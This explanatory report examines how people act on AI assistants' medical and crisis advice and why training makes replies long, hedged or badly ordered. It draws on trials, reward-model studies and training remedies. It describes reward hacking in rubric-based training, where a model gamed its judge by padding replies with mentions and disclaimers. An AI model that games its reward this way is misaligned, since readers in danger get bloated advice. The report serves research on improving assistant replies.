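People using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases. This was well above the 20% expected from random guessing but no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. In all four groups, people tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Even so, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such a model to friends or family for medical purposes.

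The table shows two separate losses. The first occurs because users don't tell the model enough. The Oxford researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two people with the scenario of a bleed around the brain both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

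The second loss bears more directly on long replies. A relevant condition came up in at least about two-thirds of the conversations. Even if every relevant condition that users listed came from those conversations, at most about half of the mentions reached their answers. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. They had trouble choosing among several possible causes, much as a reader of CARE-Bench's mixed action signals has to choose among several possible steps.

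The trial can't show whether long replies caused the second loss, because the researchers did not vary the length of the replies or the order of the information in them. A user may have overlooked the right condition in the last paragraph of a reply, or seen it early and then dropped it when the model suggested something else. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail.

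The researchers also tracked the names of conditions through the conversations, but not the recommended actions. Someone can go to hospital in time without knowing the diagnosis, so forgetting the word "meningitis" is a less serious failure than staying at home. Part of the error in choosing care came from the models, which were right only 56.3% of the time on average when given the whole scenario.

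All three models date from 2024. Today's models are much stronger and should make fewer mistakes, but a better answer does not help a user who fails to pick it out. The participants were also paid £2.25 to play patients, and were not in pain or afraid. Real patients have more reason to read carefully and can check their own bodies for symptoms. But acute stress makes it harder to sort information, so real patients might do even worse when a model offers several suggestions.

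Simulated patients don't reproduce these losses well. When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Its results for each scenario barely predicted how well real people had named conditions.

An assistant could reduce the first loss by asking for the missing facts, but this may change how people read the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. The half who first answered two clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement they had been given. If the same happens in a medical conversation, a few questions could make a person quicker to follow an instruction to call an ambulance, but also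 quicker to accept false reassurance.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length and stated certainty of answers independently in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people exam and trivia questions, each with a model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some answers gave no reasons and had about nine words. Others included a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (a median of 64 to 115).

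People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help them judge whether the answer was right. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to mean much.

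An explanation could help or harm someone in danger by making the advice more believable. This is useful when the advice is "call an ambulance", and it fits the alert experiments, in which longer messages generally raised belief. But a paragraph of physiology would probably also make bad advice more believable, such as telling someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within 48 hours. The reader has no reliable way to tell whether an explanation supports good advice or bad.

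The "long" explanations in this experiment were also short for crisis replies, with a longest median of 115 words compared with 320 in *DistressBench*. In longer replies, confidence might keep rising, or readers might lose patience. Participants also had to give a rating every time, so the experiment can't show when people stop reading.

Some evidence about longer replies comes from teaching. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, analysed messages that university students sent to an AI tutor during a course on artificial intelligence. Another model labelled each message for signs of confusion or understanding. In the 1,718 cases where a confused student wrote again, the longer the tutor's reply, the less likely the student's next message was to show understanding and the more likely it was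 to show renewed confusion.

This study was observational, so the difficulty of the problems could explain the result. Difficult problems probably lead to longer replies and also leave more students confused, whatever the length of the reply. The measure of understanding is also narrow. It relies on remarks such as "I see" or correct use of the idea in the next message, so the data leave out students who understood and closed the window without replying.

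The content of the longer replies seems to have mattered too. Replies with an analogy, a comparison or a worked example more often preceded a message that showed understanding. Encouragement and sympathy had no detectable association with understanding or confusion. These findings are a reason to use extra words to make an instruction concrete. They don't show that warmth is useless to someone in distress, because a student who can't get code to run needs a different kind of comfort from a person who wants to die.

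### Lists that look like rankings

Assistants often give advice as a list, and readers may take the first item to be the most important, though there is little direct evidence of this. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public about vaccines, opioid use and partner violence. Participants said that the lists in AI answers may imply an unintended order of importance. The researchers did not test whether reordering a list changes which step people choose.

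The remark is plausible, and the same discussions suggest why it could matter in cases of domestic violence. Professionals who work with survivors said that a safety plan always comes first and that leaving it out is harmful. One of them warned that telling an abusive partner about new boundaries can set off further abuse. An assistant might list "set clear boundaries" first and "make a safety plan" fifth, because general relationship advice tends to start with boundaries. A reader who follows the list in order would then risk further abuse before having a safety plan. Putting the safety plan first would help, but the reply should also drop the advice about boundaries or explain when it is unsafe.

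Participants said that getting the order right often takes years of work with the people concerned. A model could therefore follow a rule to put the most urgent step first and still choose the wrong step.

### Hedges about facts

Experiments on hedging have mostly tested hedged claims, not hedged instructions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group answered without AI. The other three saw answers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them right and half wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers, including both right and wrong ones, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

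| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges went in the same direction but could be due to chance. Because exactly half the AI's answers were right, the two columns allow a rough estimate of where the improvement came from. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted, and w the share of wrong ones. Then

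agreement = (r + w) ÷ 2, and accuracy = (r + 1 − w) ÷ 2.

Without hedges, people accepted an estimated 95% of the AI's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. This pattern agrees with the researchers' own exploratory analysis. People could reject more of the wrong answers because they had time to check. Everyone was free to follow the links or search the web, and the group with no AI, nearly all of whom searched, did at least as well as any other.

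The hedges seem to have encouraged this kind of milling. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. In the impersonal group, hedged answers took an average of 2.23 minutes and the others 1.84, a difference of about 23 seconds. That extra time is useful for a question about a rare disease, but when a father has chest pain it delays the call, and his daughter may find a reassuring page about heartburn while she searches.

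The balance also depends on how often the assistant is right. Kim and colleagues used an AI that was wrong half the time, so doubting it helped. Advice to call an ambulance for chest pressure with sweating is hardly ever wrong, so hedging it has much less benefit.

Frequent hedging also made people less willing to use the system again. On a five-point scale, willingness to rely on it was 2.91 in the group shown first-person hedges and 3.25 in the group shown no hedges. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A person who has come to expect noncommittal replies may not take the next one seriously, even if it contains an emergency instruction.

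Hedges are more useful when they reflect how confident the model is. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people's confidence rose as the model's wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". When the researchers used only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, computed from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate, though, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A person in danger has the same problem, so learning that the assistant is unsure doesn't help them much unless the reply also says what to do about it.

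Showing uncertainty in other ways doesn't automatically make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and displayed the model's uncertainty as a bar, as a diagram of its reasoning steps or as red shading on individual words. Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, against 67.4% with no display). The diagram made them less likely to open the links or search the web. None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. The study tested graphics and numbers rather than worded hedges.

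### Disclaimers about AI in general

The warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help readers judge which parts of a reply are likely to be wrong. In a reply about chest pain, it applies equally to the sentence about calling an ambulance and the one about heartburn.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the generic line at the bottom of the screen. They showed 500 US adults the same five health conversations with ChatGPT. One group saw only the generic line, while the others first read a series of cards about the risks of AI, each with an example of a bad answer. The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards written specifically about health reduced it further. People became less willing to follow AI advice, but no more confident about deciding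 when to use AI (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance).

Lower trust without better judgement is a problem in an emergency, because it could make people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. However, the study measured attitudes and didn't require anyone to decide whether to act. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show the effect of the generic warning alone.

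The cards made people less likely to prefer AI over a search engine for medical questions, but didn't change their preference for AI when they wanted emotional companionship. A disclaimer may therefore have the least effect on people who turn to an assistant because they are lonely or in despair. The researchers draw a likely remedy from older work on health campaigns. A meta-analysis of 127 papers found that frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond. By the same logic, an assistant that says "I can't examine you" is more useful if it adds "so call this number now".

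### Advice that depends on a missing fact

Some replies hedge by giving different instructions for different circumstances, which can be medically appropriate. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on 60 medical cases and found four replies from one model, Gemma 3 12B, that listed levels of urgency without choosing one. In a case with symptoms of high blood pressure, the model advised going to the emergency room if the reading was over 180/120, seeing a doctor the same or the next day if somewhat lower, and waiting a week or two if lower still. It then asked for the reading.

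A clinician who did not know which model had written the replies judged three of these four appropriate. A scoring system that allows only one level of urgency per reply can't represent advice that includes more than one. Two AI judges that had to choose a single level placed all four replies at "see a doctor in the next few weeks", although one reply told some patients to go to the emergency room at once.

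The clinician objected to the hedging in a different case, an emergency. The AI judges had read that reply as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The clinician thought it avoided a decision when the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation. This is one person's opinion of one case in a sample of 16, so it can't show how often the problem arises. It does illustrate that conditional advice is dangerous when the user has already supplied the fact it depends on.

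Conditional advice also requires the reader to know the fact it depends on. Someone with a blood pressure monitor can find the right tier in a minute, but someone without one can't tell which of the three instructions applies and may settle on the mildest. Such a reply should therefore also include what to do if the reader can't get the missing fact. If the symptoms are serious enough, the safe default is to seek care without it.

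### Unsure about the cause, firm about the action

Removing every hedge would create a different danger, because readers are poor at spotting confident mistakes. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could tell whether a doctor or an AI had written a medical answer only about half the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Some people take a model's tone as evidence. One participant in the Oxford trial justified a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

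Needless emergency visits also matter, since they delay care for other patients. The Oxford researchers found no significant sign that the models made people overrate the urgency of their cases, and people more often underrated it. But the researchers warn that developers have an incentive to make their models cautious, and that health services could face a flood of unnecessary requests. This worry seems reasonable, since ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in most of the home-care scenarios.

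Much of the conflict disappears once a reply treats the cause and the action separately. Suppose that p is the probability of an emergency, H is the harm of failing to call when there is one, and C is the cost of calling when there isn't. Calling is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H).

If, for illustration, a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless call, calling an ambulance is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A 20% chance of a heart attack is about ten times that threshold, so the assistant should be firm about calling an ambulance while acknowledging that the cause is probably something else. "This may not be a heart attack, but it could be. Call an ambulance now" is accurate about both the diagnosis and what to do. "I'm not sure, but you might want to call an ambulance" wrongly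 applies the doubt about the diagnosis to the instruction.

The Oxford researchers illustrate their trial with an exchange of this type. The assistant suggests that a severe headache might be meningitis, and the user decides to go to urgent care because the symptoms "could mean meningitis". The user can make that decision without a diagnosis because the possibility is serious enough to justify the trip.

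The formula also shows when a firm instruction is wrong. If the chance of an emergency is half of one percent, telling people to call an ambulance would send about 200 to hospital for each one who needed it. When the probability is close to the threshold, or one more fact would move it well above or below, the assistant should ask a question, and can do so just as plainly. The formula fits suicidal distress less well, because calling may lead to an involuntary hold or the loss of the person's trust, and the harm these do differs greatly from person to person.

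Doubt in the first half of such a reply might still weaken the second half, as the confusion over the milder earthquake message suggests. But that message combined an uncertain forecast with a half-hearted ending, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It is safer for an assistant to give its uncertainty as the reason for acting: "I can't tell from here whether this is a heart attack, so call an ambulance now and let the crew check him."

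## Why do AI assistants write long replies?

Training pushes assistants towards long replies, but probably not because people strongly prefer them. Raters favour longer replies only slightly, and they dislike padding. Some preference models have turned that slight preference into a strong one, while several newer ones tend to favour shorter replies. Rubrics also encourage length, because they award most of their points for including something and almost none for where it appears.

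### From comparisons to a training signal

Each comparison that developers collect consists of a message, two replies and a person's choice between them. The preference model that they fit to these comparisons takes a message and a reply and produces a single number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a strength of e^r and makes the chance that a person prefers A equal to A's share of the total strength:

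P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the preference model until its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The records contain no reasons for the choices, so if people tended to choose the longer reply, attaching some reward to length itself will improve the fit.

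Suppose that a preference model adds 0.4 reward per 100 words. Two replies to the daughter whose father has chest pain are equally good, but one is 200 words longer. The longer reply scores 0.8 higher, so the model predicts that people will prefer it 69% of the time. If the shorter reply is better by 0.5, perhaps because it opens by telling her to call an ambulance, the longer one still scores 0.3 higher, and the model predicts that people will prefer it 57% of the time. The shorter reply would have to be better by more than 0.8 to get the higher score.

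In the next stage the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the starting model (the assistant as it was before this stage), since it might otherwise find strange text that happens to score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the objective as

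average reward − β × drift from the starting model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and drift is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(r ÷ β).

This step can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of the two replies to the daughter, and β is 0.2. The longer, worse reply leads by 0.3, so training multiplies its odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The assistant now writes that reply 82% of the time, although the preference model gave it only a 57% chance of being preferred. These percentages are only an illustration, because real training stops short of the ideal solution and a real assistant can choose from far more than two replies.

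### How far models and people disagree about length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) put small models through this process with three sets of comparisons. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Comparisons | Longer reply preferred | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human raters | 55.7% | 100 to 230 | 2.0% |
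| Technical questions, website upvotes | 59.6% | 203 to 257 | 53.4% |
| Conversations, machine-made preferences | 63.1% | 59 to 94 | 27.2% |

The last column shows the change in reward from before to after training among replies of similar length. On the general questions, the reward barely rose in this comparison, so nearly all of the assistant's overall gain came from writing longer replies.

A further experiment replaced the preference model with a rule that rewarded replies only for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting replies to the starting model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of cases, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after ordinary training. The judges may have favored longer replies, but length alone didn't determine their choices. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave longer text but won only 48% of the time.

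Raters had only a weak preference for length, choosing the longer reply in 55.7% of comparisons. But the preference model's rewards had a correlation of 0.72 with length among replies to the same question. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to the few comparisons that were easy for the model. It learned little from most of the data, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer reply.

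Later work separated length from content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write a longer and a shorter version of the answer to each of 100 real questions, with instructions to change only the length. Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, whereas people chose it 33.7% of the time. The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, even though the human raters often disagreed with one another.

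The people who rated the padded replies disliked the extra length, while the raters in the 2023 data slightly favoured longer replies. This is probably because longer replies in ordinary data often contain more information, and the padding added none. A preference model trained only on ordinary data can't easily distinguish padding from useful detail.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same kind of test on list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across these four features and length, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The choices mostly matched for lists, which people also like, but differed more than half the time for vagueness. There, the reward models often gave a higher score to an answer that touched on many aspects than to one that explained a single aspect properly. Three of the researchers acted as the human judges for vagueness,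 and the questions were about language technology, so the result may not carry over to advice. The preference is still worrying in an assistant that has to choose between eight brief suggestions and one usable instruction.

Not all newer reward models prefer longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using right and wrong answers of ordinary length (under 200 words) and right answers lengthened to about 477 words. An older model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of ordinary length, but usually picked the right answer when it was lengthened. Several newer models scored the lengthened answers lower, sometimes below a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

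People's own bias toward longer replies also looks small in recent data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a typical study, found that people were only slightly more likely to choose a longer reply, and that length alone could not distinguish the chosen replies from the rejected ones. The reward models behind ChatGPT and Claude aren't public, so nobody outside the companies can say whether those models favor longer or shorter replies.

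Preference models are an even less convincing explanation for hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and found that all five models scored them lower. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged, and the models also scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. These were factual answers, and a preference model might score "you might consider calling" differently. But if assistants have learned to soften their instructions, a general reward for sounding unsure is probably not the reason.

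### Why rubrics reward adding

For open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, developers can replace the preference model with a rubric for each question. An AI judge scores the reply against the rubric, with the score calculated as in *DistressBench*, and that score is the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 12,519 medical questions. Its average reply grew from 2,086 characters (about 350 words) to 5,778 (about 960 words), which would increase the reading time from a minute and a half to four minutes.

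The same model's replies also grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444 on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The researchers sorted the criteria in their own rubrics by what each rewards.

| What the criteria reward | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning topics and stating facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
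| Disclaimers and advice to see a professional | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Avoiding errors and unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Criteria for what a reply should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and the model got better at meeting them. It got slightly worse at leaving out what it should avoid. The largest rise was in disclaimers and referrals. Under one such criterion, the reply should recommend consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action, which is reasonable advice for someone thinking of changing a medicine but would give the daughter an extra step before calling an ambulance.

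Three leading AI models, judging with the rubric, preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions, but judges from the same three models preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% when working without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's replies 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall. They were instructed to penalise padding and count false claims, so they weren't neutral either. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.32 over the same training, which suggests that physicians wanted some of the additions.

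Mahmoud and colleagues warn that they have shown only a correlation. Replies grew longer as the model met more of the criteria for inclusion, but they did not train a second model on a more balanced rubric to see whether its replies stayed short. Replies also grew more with a weaker judge, which credited many criteria that stronger models marked as unmet. They became 4.1 times as long, instead of 2.8 times.

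The result is unsurprising because such a rubric gives points for what a reply includes, regardless of order. Suppose that a rubric for the chest-pain message gives 10 points for telling the daughter to call an ambulance, 5 for mentioning a heart attack, 3 for asking about her father's medicines and 2 for suggesting that she unlock the front door. The reply "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now" scores 15 out of 20. A 300-word reply that covers all four items scores 20, whether it mentions the ambulance at word 5 or word 210. Adding a sentence can raise the score, and can lower it only if the sentence contradicts an earlier one or breaks one of the few criteria about what to avoid.

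Under the formula for the ideal solution, training multiplies the chances of two replies with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the starting model was four times as likely to mention the ambulance last as to mention it first, a model trained on this rubric would still be four times as likely to do so. Training would make the assistant more likely to mention the ambulance, but where it did so would depend on earlier training.

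An AI judge may rate longer answers higher even when the rubric doesn't mention length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies AI judges of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. In simulated conversations the difference in rank was larger, up to 3 places. The study compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer. It could not rule out that the longer answers were better, and the same uncertainty applies to the link between length and score in *DistressBench*.

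### Calm raters, legal caution and useful detail

The people who compare replies aren't in danger while they do it. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their online raters a dollar for three to four minutes' work, told them to look closely at content and formatting, and required a written reason for each choice. Someone working under those instructions will read both replies to the end, so putting an urgent step in the last line hardly affects them. A frightened reader might give up before reaching it, but no frightened readers took part. This may explain why comparisons contain so little information about position. It can't explain a preference for padding, because these raters rejected padding.

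Raters may also encourage warmth. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, the chosen replies were slightly more positive and supportive in tone than the rejected ones. A sympathetic opening is often right for someone in distress, but it puts any urgent instruction later in the reply.

Fear of liability is a common and plausible explanation for cautious replies. A lawyer can easily point to a warning that an assistant left out, whereas a warning late in a long reply was at least given. There is little evidence for this explanation, however, because developers rarely publish the legal advice behind their training. The models in *DistressBench* also rarely gave the disclaimers that its rubrics asked for, which would be surprising if fear of lawsuits shaped every reply. Legal caution may better explain referrals to professionals, which protect the company and can also help the user.

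A longer reply may be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and readers of the fuller tsunami message understood it better than readers of the 140-character one. A developer who treats all length as bias will remove useful content. Crude remedies can also cause other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in training, the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

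In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the content of 500 replies from ten models to mostly factual questions. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, helpful additions about 21%, explanations 11.5% and politeness 5.2%. About 18% was irrelevant, but much of that came from a few small models, so the share is probably lower today. The proportions were similar within each family of models regardless of size, and the researchers conclude that training affects them more than size does. Newer models tended to add more information and explanation than older ones.

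About 19% of these replies did not begin with the core answer, usually because the model opened with conversational remarks. The rest did, so assistants can evidently lead with the answer when a question has one short answer. When someone in trouble asks "What should I do?", the question seldom seems to have one short answer, and the assistant has to decide which of several true and helpful statements to treat as the answer.

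*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives some evidence that models are bad at this kind of selection. Kim and Kim asked models 1,024 questions that have several valid explanations and requested only one type, such as the economic causes of the fall of Rome. On the simplest questions, most models covered over 90% of the explanations requested, but about half or more of the explanations they gave were of other types. When Kim and Kim supplied documents containing only the relevant facts, the replies became 29.5% shorter on average but hardly more selective. An assistant could likewise halve the length of its reply to the daughter and still cover heartburn, rest, medicines and the ambulance.

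### Long turns and later mistakes

Long replies may also harm the assistant's performance as a conversation goes on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. Models usually solve these tasks when they receive all the details at once, but in the test a simulated user revealed the details one message at a time. In the basic comparison, the average score fell from about 90% with the full instructions to about 65% when the details came gradually.

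The researchers ran each model ten times on each task and sorted the ten conversations by the average length of the model's turns. Conversations with the shortest turns scored 40.7 on average, and those with the longest scored 35.6. The pattern held for five of the six kinds of task. In the sixth, where the model had to call software tools, conversations with the shortest turns scored lowest.

The comparison is between attempts by the same model at the same task, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. Confusion might, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more. But Laban and Hayashi think it is mainly the long replies that lead to the errors. In a long early reply, the model tends to fill gaps with assumptions, which it later treats as if the user had supplied them. The timing of answers supports this view. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models that offered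 a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4.

People describing symptoms also tend to give the facts a few at a time, as many did in the Oxford trial. If the daughter first says only that her father feels unwell after dinner, a long reply about indigestion could commit the assistant to that idea before she mentions the pressure in his chest. A short question would be less risky. However, nobody in this experiment was ill, and the simulated users read every word, so the five-point difference does not account for anything a real reader would have missed.

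## How can a model be trained to put the urgent action first?

Developers have several ways to stop training from making replies longer, and the best of them reduce quality only slightly. But these methods limit only length, and a short reply can still leave "call an ambulance" to its last line. To train a model to put the urgent action first, a developer would probably have to reward that order directly, and only when the situation is urgent. No published experiment seems to have done this for people in crisis, so the reward proposed below is only an illustration.

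### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, counters length bias by splitting the reward into two numbers, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. During training, their sum has to predict which reply people chose, as a single reward normally would. Training also tries to minimise

|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length,

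which is lowest when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q is unrelated to it. Another term discourages the two numbers from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards r_L and trains the assistant on r_Q alone.

The test data contained a natural bias, since people had chosen the longer reply 66% of the time.

| Reward model | Correct when people chose the longer reply | Correct when people chose the shorter reply |
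|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

With ODIN, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students who compared replies of similar length preferred those from assistants trained with ODIN. But when people had preferred the shorter reply, ODIN picked the longer one more than half the time.

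One possible reason is that ODIN measures the correlation between reward and length across replies to many different questions. A reward can be unrelated to length across a whole collection and still be higher for the longer of two replies to the same question. Fein and colleagues found this problem in another published correction. That correction reduced the average correlation across all replies from 0.32 to 0.04, but among replies to the same question the correlation was 0.12, no better than the 0.10 without any correction.

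Many developers do without a separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the assistant straight from pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length term to it. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β × (g_chosen − g_rejected) + α × (length_chosen − length_rejected)),

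where σ is the logistic function and g is the logarithm of how much likelier the assistant has become to write that reply since training began. If people chose the longer reply, the α term treats length as part of the explanation, and the assistant learns less from the pair.

At the start of training, both values of g are zero. With α at 0.01 per token, a pair whose chosen reply is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one gets a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose chosen reply is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. Without the length term, both would get 0.5.

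In one dataset, the chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary preference optimisation roughly doubled the length of the assistant's answers. Adding the length term kept answers much closer to their original length. GPT-4, acting as judge, also preferred these answers to equally long ones from an assistant trained with a stronger drift penalty. The win rate was close to 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries.

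If the chosen and rejected replies have the same length, the formula's α term is zero, and the assistant can learn only from their other differences. A developer could therefore teach order by taking a long reply, moving the urgent action from the end to the beginning, and marking the new version as chosen and the original as rejected. The two replies would contain the same sentences and differ only in their order. Such pairs would take little work to make, but someone would still have to identify the urgent action correctly.

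### Removing the length direction inside a reward model

A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, its activations, before it computes the reward. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of that list that represents length. They averaged the activations for wordy correct answers to mathematics questions, subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the length direction. For any new reply with activations h, they replaced h with

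h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The reward model needs no retraining.

The table shows how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, before and after the change. The incorrect answers were of ordinary length throughout.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before and after | Verbose correct answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% to 45.8% | 83.7% to 46.6% |
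| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% to 78.9% | 67.5% to 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% to 84.5% | 71.0% to 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% to 75.3% | 67.7% to 69.8% |

Without the length direction, the older model did no better than guessing, while the four newer ones became less biased against long answers. A developer who expects this kind of correction to shorten an assistant's replies might therefore get longer ones. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

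Removing the hedging direction in the same way almost eliminated the reward models' penalty for hedged correct answers. That is an improvement when facts are doubtful, but in a crisis reply it might also reduce the penalty for "you might want to call an ambulance". Fein and colleagues didn't test instructions of this kind.

### Why a length penalty is not enough

A simpler remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for every word. At 1 point per 100 words, "call an ambulance now" lowers the score by 0.04 points, the same as any other four words. Whether training removes that sentence or four words of padding depends entirely on the quality score. If the judge accepts "seek medical help" elsewhere in the reply, the assistant scores higher by leaving out the instruction to call an ambulance. A hard limit is even cruder, since in the chest-pain example a limit of 200 words would cut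 off Reply A just before it tells the daughter to call.

A length penalty can also reverse what the assistant learns. In a common training method, the assistant writes several replies to the same message, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a judge who ignores order gives Replies A and C 8 out of 10 for quality, and gives the shorter Reply B 7 because it explains less. The average is 7.7, so training encourages A and C. With a penalty of 1 point per 100 words, the scores become 5.0 for A, 5.8 for B and 5.0 for C, with an average of 5.3, so training encourages only B. It discourages C as strongly as A, even though C's instruction to the daughter to call an ambulance comes at word 5.

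In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied a published length adjustment to stored groups of replies. When the quality scores were finely graded, the adjustment switched training from encouraging a reply to discouraging it, or the reverse, in 11.73% of cases. When they simplified the same scores to pass or fail, the rate was 0.30%. Advice to someone in danger nearly always needs graded scores, so the problem is likely to be worse there than in mathematics.

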